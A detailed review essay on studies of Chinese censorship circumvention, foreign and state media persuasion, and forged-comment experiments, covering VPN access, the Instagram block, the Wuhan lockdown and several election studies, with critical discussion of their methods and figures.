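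Encouragement with access raised the share of students planning to apply to graduate schools abroad by 13.5 percentage points, from 21.1% among the other students. Students who received both also reported discussing politics with other students somewhat more often, but they were no more likely to say they had joined a protest or voted for local representatives. A student can apply abroad alone and safely, whereas protesting is safer in a crowd. The experiment informed only a few hundred students scattered across two campuses, so none of them could have learned from it that a crowd would turn up. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a whole city read the same news.

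### How large the effects are

The encouraged students closed about 70% of the gap in political attitudes between the control group and the existing users, and about half of the gap in knowledge. These are large effects for a few minutes' reading a week. Chen and Yang estimate a median persuasion rate of 44.8% across their outcomes, compared with 3% to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

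That persuasion rate depends on an estimate of the effect on regular users of the software, and regular use is a poor measure of whether students read the news. Students with access alone became regular users nearly as often as the encouraged ones (40% against 46%) but hardly changed. Averaging the two groups probably understates the effect of the news on people who read it, and it makes the rate hard to compare with rates for a television channel. The intent-to-treat figures in the table don't have this problem.

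The researchers also ranked all participants on all the outcomes combined. According to Lantern's summary of the published article, the median encouraged student rose from the 47th percentile to the 56th (55th in the 2018 draft). This sounds modest beside an effect of 0.85 standard deviations on attitudes, partly because the encouraged students made up more than a third of those ranked, and students who move up together do not overtake one another.

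### Roommates

A few readers might be enough to inform a campus if they told their friends. Students at these universities live four to a room, and the researchers tested whether students did better on the quizzes when a roommate read blocked news. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports that when a student read foreign news and learned of a sensitive event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

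At that rate, a student with three uninformed roommates passes the news to about 0.4 of them on average, too few for it to spread across a campus. Existing users could not make up the difference, because three-quarters of them had a roommate who also got round the Firewall and so had less to learn from them. The researchers calculated that even if existing users had been spread evenly across the dormitories, students would have had to pass on the news in nearly every conversation for everyone to hear it.

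Political caution may only partly explain why so little news passes between students. Chen and Yang cite a study of Harvard undergraduates in which neutral information passed between friends at a similar rate, about 10%. Censored news is also harder to spread because people who have never heard of an event cannot ask about it. Informed students may not raise it either, because they tend to assume that everyone else already knows.

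### Simulating wider access

The researchers then used these estimates to simulate what would happen if everyone had access. They calculated each student's chance of correctly answering one question, on the Panama Papers. They first worked out the chance that the student learned about the leak directly, which depended on whether the student read foreign news, and then the chance that the student heard about it from informed roommates.

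Giving every student the software raised the share of correct answers by only 3 percentage points, because few would have used it for news and those few would not have told many others. Also giving everyone the same encouragement raised the share by another 30 points, to 98%. About half of the gain came from roommates, who matter much more when most of them are informed. If each informed roommate has a 12.7% chance of passing on a story, a student with three of them has about a one-in-three chance of hearing it.

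This supports calling Chinese censorship porous, meaning that it works despite cheap ways around it because few people try them. The state can leave gaps for businesses and scholars who need the global internet, because most people don't use them. But this reliance on most people not trying makes the system fragile if something makes many of them curious at once.

The 98% is close to a best case, though, because a campus where everyone had been encouraged would know about the scandals but miss much of the other news. The Panama Papers were one of the biggest stories of the period, and 56% of students with neither foreign news nor a treated roommate could already answer the question. Reading foreign news raised the chance of a correct answer by 33 percentage points on this story, 18 on Carrie Lam's appointment as Hong Kong's leader, and 8 on cuts in steel production. All students who read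 foreign news and had at least two treated roommates knew about the Panama Papers, but only half knew about Carrie Lam and about a third knew about the steel cuts.

The simulation also assumes that 72% of the newly exposed students would continue paying for access, which would keep the share of correct answers above 90%. That 72% is well above the 23% of the encouraged group who paid when the researchers asked, and above the 52% who either paid or said they would buy something.

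### Other people, other years

The students differed from other Chinese citizens, and it is hard to say whether they were more or less responsive as a result. They were curious and good with technology, which might make them more responsive. They were also better informed to begin with and had more to gain from the existing system, which might make them less so. Within the sample, the effects were larger for students who knew less at the start, had more favourable views of the government, or came from poorer families or families outside the Communist Party. This suggests that the news might influence other citizens at least as much if they read it. But Chen and Yang tested many subgroups and advise caution. It may also be much easier to turn a student who likes reading into a regular reader than a factory worker with little free time.

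Every student in the encouraged group got the newsletters first and the paid quizzes second, so the experiment cannot show whether payment would have worked without the two months of newsletters. It also promoted only one newspaper. Outside the experiment, nobody pays Chinese readers to open the *New York Times*, and the newspaper cannot easily advertise to people whom the Firewall keeps off its site. A VPN is cheap for readers who already want one, but the Firewall makes it expensive for a publisher to persuade others to want one. Lantern, which makes such software and so has an interest in the matter, concluded that these tools should open on good blocked content instead of a blank browser.

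The experiment ran during a lenient and eventful period. No Chinese law explicitly regulated VPNs when it began, and the news during the experiment included a Chinese stock market slump, the Panama Papers and an American election. In January 2017 the government required VPN providers to register, and that July Apple removed unregistered VPN apps from its Chinese store. Earlier crackdowns had been temporary, but a student who lost access permanently could not keep using the uncensored internet, however much she valued it.

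The simulation leaves out reactions of this kind. It covers what happens when a few hundred students gain access and the authorities don't respond. If millions gained access, reading foreign news might lose whatever stigma it has, which would make the effects larger, or the government might close the gaps it now tolerates. A crackdown could also draw attention to what it blocks. The censors blocked *The Economist* in April 2016 after it criticised China's leaders, and the students in the experiment who noticed began spending significantly more time reading it.

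## What happened when information was suddenly blocked or let in

The Beijing students could ignore blocked news because they hadn't lost access to anything. But governments sometimes cut off a popular service overnight, and a foreign broadcast may reach one valley but not the next. Researchers use such events as natural experiments to study outcomes, such as votes, that no experimenter would be allowed to tamper with. But they have to argue that who gained or lost access was effectively random.

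### How an event can replace a coin toss

Some studies compare the same people before and after a sudden change, alongside a group the change did not affect. In an invented example, 100 people a day in mainland China and 50 in Hong Kong sign up for a website. Then the government blocks a different website on the mainland, and daily sign-ups rise to 160 on the mainland and 55 in Hong Kong. Mainland sign-ups grow by 60% and Hong Kong's by 10%, so the block is estimated to have multiplied mainland sign-ups by 1.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.45.

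That estimate is right only if mainland sign-ups would also have grown by 10% without the block, the block changed nothing in Hong Kong, and nothing else affected mainland sign-ups at the same time. A sudden block makes it easier to rule out slow trends such as rising incomes, which cannot cause an overnight jump. But the event that provoked the block may also change what people want to read. This is the main worry in studies of censorship, because governments tend to block things during unrest.

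Other studies compare places that could receive a broadcast with places that could not. A hill may block a foreign transmitter's signal in one village while the next village gets a clear picture. If only terrain and the transmitter's position decide who gets the signal, any political differences between villages with and without it should come from the broadcasts. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how the villages voted before the broadcasts began. Many people who can receive a channel never watch it, so comparing places gives an intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of having access to the channel.

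### The Instagram block

On 26 September 2014 protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins over changes to the electoral system. Three days later the Chinese government blocked Instagram, which had stayed open on the mainland after the government blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. For *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 public Instagram posts that users had tagged with a mainland location that September and October. Anyone who posted from the mainland after the block must have been using a VPN or something similar.

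The average number of people posting each day in this sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376. About 47% of users stopped posting, although a VPN was not hard to get. The other 53% kept posting, a much higher share than the 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users who got round the Firewall by earlier estimates. Those who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who left, which fits the idea that they stayed out of habit.

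Some of them may have already had a VPN, but the download charts show that many did not. On 28 September, VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China, and the next day it was sixth. Four of the ten most downloaded free productivity apps that day were VPNs, up from none the day before.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people crossed the Firewall to stay on Instagram. They multiply the 3,376 daily posters by 4, because they searched areas with about a quarter of the population, and by 30, assuming that one user in thirty posts on a given day. They then multiply by 40 if one in forty tags a location, which gives 16 million, or by 20 if one in twenty does, which gives 8 million. They also reach 16 million by assuming that 5% of internet users had been on Instagram, the share who told a survey that they used Facebook. Each multiplier is uncertain, so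 "millions" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

### From pop stars to politics

When China blocked Instagram, people who bought a VPN to keep using it could also reach other blocked sites, including Twitter. On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts on the mainland jumped by more than 600%, and the number of people tweeting from there rose by about 30%. Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump.

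The newcomers differed from established mainland users. About 80% had set their account to Chinese, compared with 39% of established users, and only half as many lived in Beijing or Shanghai. Hobbs and Roberts found that almost 80% of the first ten accounts newcomers followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Newcomers mentioned Hong Kong politics in 1% of their first ten tweets, compared with 3% of established users' tweets, but by their second day they mentioned it about as often as established users did.

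The newcomers' behaviour suggests that they did not join Twitter to follow the protests. They began by following pop stars, which is unlikely for people who had come for the protests, and 3% of mainland tweets on 29 September mentioned Instagram, three times the usual share. Two other arguments from Hobbs and Roberts are less convincing. They note that the first two days of protest brought no surge, but police in Hong Kong fired tear gas on the evening of 28 September, so a surge of interest in the news would also have arrived on the 29th. They also note that Twitter use did not rise in Hong Kong, where interest was greatest, but residents there had plenty of other ways to follow events in their own streets.

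Wikipedia traffic also suggests that the Instagram block led people in China to start using VPNs. In 2014 the Firewall blocked only particular pages of the Chinese-language edition, mostly political ones. On the day Instagram was blocked, these pages had about 160,000 more views than in the week before. Readers looked up Hong Kong, but also the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, past leaders and the list of websites blocked in China. Longstanding VPN users would presumably have read about these topics years earlier. However, the figures include readers outside mainland China, such as those in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

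Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect: people get a tool to keep an old habit, and the tool exposes them to things they were not looking for. It differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people want to see it. A Streisand effect would have increased the use of Instagram, but the block halved it. The gateway effect can happen without anger at the censors, so it can draw in people who do not care about politics.

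To see whether the effect lasted, Hobbs and Roberts looked at who tweeted in Chinese about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, after he died in July 2017. About three times as many of these users had joined Twitter in the week of the block as in a typical week before it. But about six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so those newcomers were, on average, about half as likely as ordinary new users to tweet about Liu three years later.

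The political audience gained from the block was also small compared with the number of people who crossed the Firewall. By 1 November, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had about 33,750 more followers than earlier trends would have predicted, which is less than 0.5% of even the lower estimate of 8 million people.

The authorities may have noticed anyway. VPN users began to report disruption in November 2014, and in January 2015 the government was said to have upgraded the Firewall. Hobbs and Roberts cannot show that the Instagram block was the reason, but the block had given millions of people a motive to buy VPNs, which gave the government a motive to disrupt them.

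### The Wuhan lockdown

On 23 January 2020 the government closed off Wuhan, the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began, and by mid-February about 780 million people in China were living under some kind of travel restriction. Officials in Wuhan had been slow to report the outbreak. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) studied what people did when they had urgent reasons to distrust the domestic news. People who were frightened and stuck at home wanted more uncensored information, though this time the state had not newly blocked a popular site.

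The number of people tweeting in Chinese from the mainland rose to 1.4 times its earlier level right after the lockdown began, and later settled at about 10% above it. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number of Twitter users doubled and was still double 30 days later. The lockdown coincided with the Lunar New Year holiday, when people have more free time. But researchers compared movement data from 2019 and 2020 and found that neither the holiday nor staying at home could account for the increase beyond the first two weeks.

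Chang and colleagues calculated that there were about 320,000 new users by taking 10% of an outside estimate of 3.2 million Twitter users in China. This assumes that the small minority of users who tag their location behave like the rest. The new users would be about one in 2,800 of the country's roughly 900 million internet users.

Many of the new arrivals sought out politics. The researchers sorted the 5,000 Chinese-language accounts that mainland users most often followed into types. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had gained 3.63 times as many new followers as their December 2019 growth rate predicted, and activists 2.97 times as many. But Hong Kong users were also following more accounts that winter. Measured relative to Hong Kong's growth, as in the sign-up example, no type of account averaged more than 1.42 times its expected number of new mainland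 followers during the lockdown. Accounts of state media and Chinese officials gained only slightly, and entertainers lost ground.

A year later, 88% to 90% of the new followers still followed accounts of the sensitive types, a higher rate than among people who began following in the weeks after the Hubei lockdown ended. But unfollowing takes effort, so people may still follow accounts they no longer read. New mainland users also kept tweeting at the same rate as those in Hong Kong and Taiwan, which is better evidence that they were still active.

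The researchers then compared Wikipedia in five languages to try to separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of a crisis in a censored country. The second column of the table shows total page views during each country's lockdown as a multiple of the December 2019 level. The other columns show how much each kind of page gained or lost relative to the rest of Wikipedia.

| Language | All pages | Current leaders | Past leaders | Pages the state had blocked |
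|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| Persian | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Russian | 1.23 | 1.73 | 0.90 | – |
| German | 1.16 | 2.36 | 1.21 | – |
| Italian | 1.47 | 3.29 | 1.17 | – |

In a crisis, people in most countries look up whoever is in charge. Readers of Chinese Wikipedia also turned to pages about past leaders and pages that the Firewall had once singled out, while readers of Persian Wikipedia turned away from pages that Iran used to block. Views of past leaders' pages rose in Germany and Italy too, which weakens the contrast with China, although Chang and colleagues attribute those increases to short spikes that did not match the lockdowns. The researchers use language as a stand-in for country, which is imperfect because Chinese Wikipedia has been blocked on the mainland since 2015 and many of its readers live elsewhere.

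Nobody knows how this reading affected people's opinion of the government. Both Chinese studies measure access and, to a small extent, public expression. Surveys cited by Chang and colleagues found that support for the Communist Party rose during the pandemic, while opinions of the United States fell sharply. People may have approved of how the government handled the virus, regardless of what they read. The foreign news may even have helped the Party, since much of the coverage of the United States was negative.

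### Signals that crossed a border or stopped at a hill

Researchers who study broadcasting can measure opinion more closely because ballots are secret and election results are reported for every district. During Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, the private channel NTV was the only national television station independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. NTV had largely inherited its transmitters from a Soviet educational channel, so their locations had little to do with the politics of 1999. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared similar areas with and without the signal.

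Where people could receive NTV, the vote for Unity, the government-backed party, was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. These effects are large, given that Unity won about 23% of the national vote. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's review of persuasion puts the persuasion rate of the message to vote for the opposition at 7.7%. Unity was only a few months old, and people may change their minds more easily about a party they barely know. Individual viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier.

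In 2014, the analogue signal of Russian state television spilled over the border and reached some Ukrainian settlements but not their neighbours. Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections that year, after President Yanukovych had abandoned his office and Russia had annexed Crimea. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared precinct-level election returns and ran their own survey. They estimate that Russian television substantially raised the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates.

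The broadcasts were most likely to sway people who had already supported pro-Russian candidates, while people who had opposed them either did not respond or moved further away, as Peisakhin and Rozenas explain in their *AJPS Author Summary* (2018). The average effect favoured Russia because the area near the border had long leaned pro-Russian. In a region full of opponents, the same programmes might have reduced the vote for pro-Russian candidates. The survey showed that viewers' attitudes had changed too, so the broadcasts did more than get existing supporters to the polls.

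German radio is a rare case in which the same stations broadcast first for the Weimar governments and then for the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without good reception. From 1929 the Weimar governments broadcast pro-government political news, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with good reception. Hitler took over the stations after becoming chancellor on 30 January 1933, and radio helped the Nazis in the election five weeks later. Afterwards it helped them recruit party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Anti-Semitic broadcasts led to more anti-Semitic acts in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but they backfired in places with little such history.

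These outcomes are votes, memberships and acts, so they are better evidence of what people did than of what they believed. Someone could join the Nazi party out of conviction, or because a job depended on it and the radio had made clear who was now in power.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) measured attitudes using surveys of young East Germans from the late 1980s that the state had kept secret. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. Among people who watched West German television because they could receive it, watching raised satisfaction with life in East Germany and with the regime.

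Fear might have raised reported satisfaction across East Germany, but it would account for the higher satisfaction in areas with Western television only if people there were more afraid. People in the area without the signal applied for exit visas more often, despite the risks, which supports the survey result. Kern and Hainmueller's explanation is that East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to put up with.

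### What decides who gains

Hobbs and Roberts expect a block to backfire mainly when it is sudden, when people cannot easily replace what they have lost, and when the government is unlikely to punish them for getting around it. Google's case in China fits this, because the government slowed its services for years before blocking them outright in 2014, and most users drifted away. When the government blocked Instagram in a day, about half its users got past the Firewall. The comparison can't show how much suddenness mattered, because Google also had a strong Chinese rival, while Instagram had no close equivalent. Both cases also fit the idea that habit matters, since a slow decline gives people time to form new habits.

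A government may not have time to censor gradually if it fears that photographs of tear gas will set off protests at home within days. Halving Instagram's audience at once may then be worth a few million new VPN users, some of whom the government can cut off later by making VPNs harder to use.

Other governments might make evasion too dangerous for a gateway effect to appear, or might shut down so much that people react differently. Hobbs and Roberts mention Navid Hassanpour's research on Egypt, where Hosni Mubarak cut off the internet during the 2011 uprising. Hassanpour argued that the shutdown helped the protests spread by removing distractions that kept people at home and pushing them to talk face to face.

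When information comes in, its effect depends more on what the audience already thinks than on the message. Russian television in Ukraine and anti-Semitic radio in Germany each gained support among people who were already sympathetic and lost some elsewhere. Such broadcasts can widen a country's divisions while barely changing its average opinion. A large average effect in one region can't be assumed to hold in another.

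Who controls the other channels also matters. Much of NTV's influence in 1999 may have come from being the only national station to broadcast the case against Unity. Most of its viewers had not heard that case on television before, just as the students in Beijing had not read about the Panama Papers in Chinese newspapers. German radio helped whichever side ran it, first the Weimar governments and then Hitler. Ukrainians near the border could compare Russian programmes with their own, which made the Russian ones easier for opponents to dismiss. But these countries differed in many other ways, and no study here varied the number of competing channels while holding everything else constant.

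A near monopoly on domestic media does not by itself determine how outside information affects beliefs, as East Germany shows. The regime ran every domestic station, but viewers could watch Western television for decades. They seem to have watched it for entertainment and become more content. In China, the government blocked a source of entertainment, and people who went over the Firewall to get it back came across political material. Ethan Zuckerman's "cute cat" theory, which Hobbs and Roberts discuss, holds that censors have the most trouble when political material is on the same sites people visit for fun. By that reasoning, blocking a popular photo app is riskier for a government than leaving it open, unless the government can supply a domestic replacement first.

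## Experiments with state media and forged comments

Researchers can decide who sees which message instead of relying on where a broadcast signal happens to reach. They have done this with a Beijing-aligned newspaper, Chinese state television, political video clips and made-up reader comments. The drawback is that participants usually see the material because a researcher asked or paid them to.

### Two weeks of the *China Times*

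In 2008 Tsai Eng-meng, a Taiwanese billionaire with large business interests in mainland China, bought the *China Times* newspaper and its television channels. Reporters have since found evidence that the group takes subsidies from the Chinese government, and former employees say it also takes editorial instructions from the government. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) tested the newspaper's effect on voters before Taiwan's general election of 11 January 2020. Beijing implicitly favoured Han Kuo-yu of the Nationalist Party (KMT), who was conciliatory towards China, over President Tsai Ing-wen.

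Four weeks before the election, Kao surveyed 2,077 adults and excluded the 195 who already read the *China Times*. Half of the other 1,882, chosen at random, got access to a website that carried 106 of the paper's political articles, unaltered, over the last two weeks of the campaign. A fifth got a similar site with the paper's entertainment news, and the rest got no site. Kao sent the first two groups daily reminders and offered them about US$5 if they averaged three minutes a day on the site. The day after the election, Kao asked everyone how they had voted.

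Support for Han rose between the two surveys by 20.3 percentage points among people with access to the political site, 8.7 points among those with access to the entertainment site and 7.7 points among those with access to neither. Access to the political site raised the vote for Han by 12.2 points compared with the other two groups combined, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 18 points. Views of China also improved, by 0.21 standard deviations.

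Kao's headline figure, 15.9%, is a persuasion rate. It estimates the share of people who voted for Han because of the site, among those who read it for at least a minute a day and did not already support him. The complier effect at the same threshold is 16.8 points. The usual formula always gives a persuasion rate larger than the complier effect, so Kao probably used slightly different inputs, but the two figures are close enough that this doesn't matter much.

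The bigger problem is that people probably dropped out for different reasons in different groups. Only 46% of participants answered the second survey, though the rate was similar in every group. Half of the people given the political site never opened it, and 88.5% of those who did open it finished the study. Nearly everyone left in that group had therefore opened the site, whereas people given no site had no reading to give up on. The entertainment group is a fairer comparison because it had the same daily task, and the result holds when Kao compares against that group alone. But the 12.2 points apply to people who finished. If the site had no effect on those who dropped out, the effect across everyone assigned to it would be between 5 and 6 points.

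### Who changed their vote

Kao counted an undecided person who ended up voting for Han as a change, and about 40% of participants were undecided a month before the election. Many were people one would expect to vote for the KMT. Among participants who had voted KMT in 2012, 35% were undecided and only 38% had settled on Han, a populist outsider with little support from the party's elite. Of those who had voted in 2012 for Tsai's party, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), 75% had already settled on Tsai.

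The newspaper's effects were concentrated among supporters of the KMT and its allies, whom Kao calls PRC-friendly, and among nonpartisans. Kao thinks the coverage helped the first group, who already leaned toward Han, make up their minds. Nonpartisans had weaker views and knew less about politics, so in Kao's view two weeks of one-sided news could give them a preference they would not otherwise have had.

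According to the supplement to *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*, access to the site raised the vote for Han more among people with less political interest. The estimated effect was 31 points among people who said they did not follow or care about the election at all, about 13 points in the middle of the five-point scale, and roughly zero at the top. These estimates come from fitting a straight line, so the one for the least interested people is the least reliable.

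Supporters of the DPP and its allies, whom Kao calls PRC-skeptical, read the site about as much as everyone else but did not switch to Han. There is some evidence that they came to like both Han and China less. Kao suggests that they felt the newspaper was trying to persuade them and reacted against it. PRC-friendly readers were much less likely to describe the *China Times* as "red media", a Taiwanese term for outlets under Beijing's influence.

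Kao also uses this backlash to address the concern about experimenter demand, where participants guess what the researcher expects and go along with it. If that had happened, Kao argues, the sceptics would have moved towards Han too. This rules out everyone going along, but the same pattern would appear if nonpartisans wanted to please the researcher and sceptics resented the exercise. Better evidence comes from a list experiment in the second survey, which found no sign that people were misreporting their votes.

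Kao estimates that Han's share of the national vote, 38.6%, would have been 1.7 points lower without the newspaper's website. Kao counts about 2 million visits that came through social media and other sites as separate people and applies the 15.9% to those who voted. But someone who follows one link from Facebook reads far less than the people behind the 15.9%, who read the *China Times* every day for two weeks. The traffic figures also date from the winter of 2024–25, long after the election. The 1.7 points are better read as an upper limit on the effect of casual visits to the site, and Tsai won by more than 18 points. Kao had no money for another survey to check whether the changes in attitude lasted.

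### Chinese state media under its own name

China addresses foreigners through openly state-owned outlets such as CGTN, its international broadcaster. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people in 19 countries watched real videos from Chinese state media, from American government broadcasters such as Voice of America, or from both. A control group watched nature videos.

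Mazzocco (2023), in *Chinese State Media Abroad*, reports results from an early version of the study, which had over 6,000 participants. In the control group, 16% preferred China's political system to the American one. Among people who watched the Chinese videos, 54% did. The American videos raised preference for the American system by 8 points. When people saw both sets of videos, opinion still moved towards China, but by less.

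Many small shifts in opinion could produce most of the jump from 16% to 54%. The published article describes the average respondent as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. Participants answered on a six-point scale, according to Domino Theory's *Chinese messaging more effective than America's*. The scale has no neutral midpoint, so a person who moves one step, from 3 to 4, crosses from one country's side to the other's.

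Participants also knew little about China. In the control group, 43% thought China had a democratic political system and 48% thought its citizens had a right to free speech. The videos may have been the most detailed account of Chinese government that many participants had seen, and participants gave their opinions soon after watching. Respondents in Africa and Latin America were the most likely to prefer the Chinese model, while Europeans and North Americans were far less likely to, even after watching the videos.

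Two of the same researchers later tested what happens when viewers can scroll away. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included clips from Chinese state media, and others included clips from influencers who praise China, many of them foreigners. The rest had only entertainment or nature clips. One participant in five had to watch every clip in full, and the others could skip.

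Each extra minute of watching the influencers made people more favourable to China by 0.1 points on a four-point scale. Each extra minute of state media made them less favourable by 0.05 points, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. State media lowered opinions of China about as much among people who had to watch as among those who could skip, but the first group was small enough that its result could be due to chance. Forced viewing therefore doesn't seem to explain why this experiment and the 19-country one had different results.

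Content may account for some of the difference between the state and influencer clips. The state clips that did the most damage criticised the United States or showed off Chinese power, while the most effective influencer clips were about modern cities, electric cars and infrastructure. Influencers may also be more credible because they don't speak for a government. The researchers used real clips, so they can't separate the two explanations. They had also warned participants about possible Chinese government content, which could have made Americans more suspicious of anything official.

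When people could skip, they watched an average of 28% of each influencer clip and 27% of each state media clip, compared with 20% for clips from TikTok's most popular celebrities. But the researchers had chosen which clips appeared in the feeds. On the real app, they found only 204 pro-China influencers among some 23,000 accounts that had posted with the tag #China, and ordinary feeds seldom show them. They also cite earlier work finding that the people CGTN persuaded most were the least likely to choose to watch it. An experiment that shows everyone the clips will overstate their effect if the persuadable people would normally watch something else.

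None of the clips changed how many people clicked to sign a petition commemorating the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and condemning the Chinese government.

### One minute of video during a consultation

In September 2023, China's parliament invited public comments for 30 days on a draft revision of a law on minor offences. The draft would have let police detain people for five to ten days for wearing clothes or spreading speech that harmed "national sentiments". Lawyers called the wording dangerously vague, while videos calling critics unpatriotic spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

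Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, ran an experiment with 2,122 people while the consultation was open. They showed some a one-minute nationalist clip from Douyin in favour of the law, others a clip criticising it, and others one of each. A control group of 359 saw no clips. The researchers removed anything that identified the clips' publishers. Each participant could then write a comment, which the team submitted anonymously to the parliament's website, so the experiment measured a real, if small, political act.

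| Clip | Critical comments | Supportive comments |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 11.4% | 5.6% |
| Nationalist, both versions | −4.8 points | +4.0 points |
| Nationalist, emotional | −7.1 | +8.1 |
| Nationalist, calm | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| Critical, both versions | +6.6 | −0.4 |
| Critical, emotional | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Critical, calm | +11.4 | −0.2 |
| One nationalist and one critical | +0.3 | +0.2 |

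The nationalist clips silenced about four in ten of the people who would otherwise have criticised the law, and nearly all of this effect came from the emotional version. Among the critical clips, it was the calm, factual one that led people to speak out, which surprised the researchers. People who saw both nationalist and critical clips behaved like people who saw neither.

These estimates are imprecise because they are based on small counts, such as the 41 people who make up 11.4% of the control group. The true effect of the nationalist clips on critical comments could plausibly be from 1 to 9 percentage points, and the effect of the critical clips from 2 to 11.

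Commenting was also much easier than usual. Participants typed into a box in a survey they were already taking, after the researchers had told them about a worker who died in a police intervention and a campaign that had changed an earlier draft law. About 19% commented for or against the law. Nationwide, 99,375 people commented, or about one in 14,000, according to slides that Fisman, Li and Miao (2026) presented in Singapore. People who go to the parliament's website on their own are presumably more determined, and a one-minute clip may deter them less.

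The researchers contacted participants again after six months and after a year, and got 173 and 160 usable replies. They found no lasting effect. About 90% could not clearly recall what the provision said, and 82% did not remember the main content of the videos. About 16% of those who had seen a nationalist clip said they would be willing to comment again, compared with 18% of the control group. But each of these groups had fewer than 100 people, so a difference of less than about 12 points could easily be due to chance. Participants' poor recall is better evidence that the effect had faded than their similar willingness to comment. The second survey could also only ask about a hypothetical comment, because the consultation was long over.

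A government trying to get through a 30-day consultation only needs the effect to last that long. That September, the 50 most relevant clips on Douyin and its rival Kuaishou had an estimated 27 million views, nearly 90% of them for clips in favour of the law. Douyin alone has more than 600 million daily users, so most of them probably never saw one. Parliament passed the law in June 2025 with much of the vague language intact, although a 2024 draft had narrowed the clothing offence to items glorifying wars of aggression. The experiment can't show that videos influenced this outcome.

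### Ten comments under a blog post

The nationalist videos argued for the law, but they also suggested that critics were unpopular. A forged comment can suggest the same thing with almost no argument. *Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of comments alone. In the experiment, 393 Americans read a blog post that either accepted or rejected the scientific consensus on climate change. Below it were ten comments under invented names, all agreeing with the post or all disagreeing.

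| Post on climate science | Comments | Estimated share of readers who agree with the post | Reader's own support for the post (1–5) | Reader's acceptance of climate science (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | Agree with post | 64.7% | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Accepts it | Disagree with post | 48.1% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Rejects it | Agree with post | 63.5% | 3.46 | 2.99 |
| Rejects it | Disagree with post | 47.8% | 3.10 | 3.19 |

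Ten hostile comments lowered people's estimate of how many readers agreed with the post by about 16 points, from a clear majority to an even split. They also lowered people's own support for the post by nearly 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Neither effect depended on which side the post took. When asked whether comments leave their opinion of a post unaffected, participants on average neither agreed nor disagreed.

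Their views on climate change itself moved much less. Comments that accepted the science raised acceptance by about 0.1 points on average, which could be chance. Lewandowsky and colleagues did find a clear effect among the 183 people who had spent a plausible time reading the comments. They also argue, based on their model, that comments work indirectly by changing what people think other readers believe, which in turn changes their own beliefs.

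Random assignment supports the first step in that model, but the second rests on a correlation, which could arise because people who accept climate science assume that other readers do too. The model implies that contrarian comments under the pro-science post would lower acceptance by 0.13 points, but the averages in the table differ by 0.01. The researchers' suggestion that such comments could lead many undecided blog readers to reject the science goes further than their data.

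Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, placed forged comments modelled on Russian propaganda under news items about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, Syria's use of toxic gas, and the manipulation of the 2016 American election. A few comments were enough to bias people's impression of public opinion in the intended direction. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, showed pro-Russian comments to 2,353 people and found that the comments changed people's own opinions and made them less certain.

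Comments may have changed opinions more easily here than in the climate experiment because most people have given less thought to a poisoning or a gas attack abroad than to climate change. That would fit Kao's finding that the *China Times* mainly influenced people who paid little attention to the election. But the experiments differed in many other ways.

Both teams also tried to protect people by warning them beforehand, which psychologists call inoculation. Only one of three kinds of warning helped, the kind that rebutted the specific arguments participants were about to see. Its protection soon wore off, and the comments could still sway people who had received a warning. Zerback and colleagues conclude that warnings need to address particular issues and continue over time. This is hard to do, since whoever writes the warnings has to know in advance which claims are coming.

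### Staying silent with the same opinion

An invented example shows how comments can silence people without persuading them. Sixty of the 100 people in an office dislike a new rule, but each will criticise it aloud only if she thinks enough of the office dislikes it. For 20 of them, enough means at least 40%, for another 20 it means 50%, and for the last 20 it means 60%. At first all 60 correctly guess that 60% dislike the rule, so they all speak up.

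Then someone posts forged comments on the staff forum, and everyone's guess falls by 16 points, the same drop as in the climate experiment. At 44%, only the first 20 people still speak. Their colleagues now hear 20 critics instead of 60 and lower their guesses again. Once the guess drops below 40%, nobody speaks, even though 60 people still dislike the rule.

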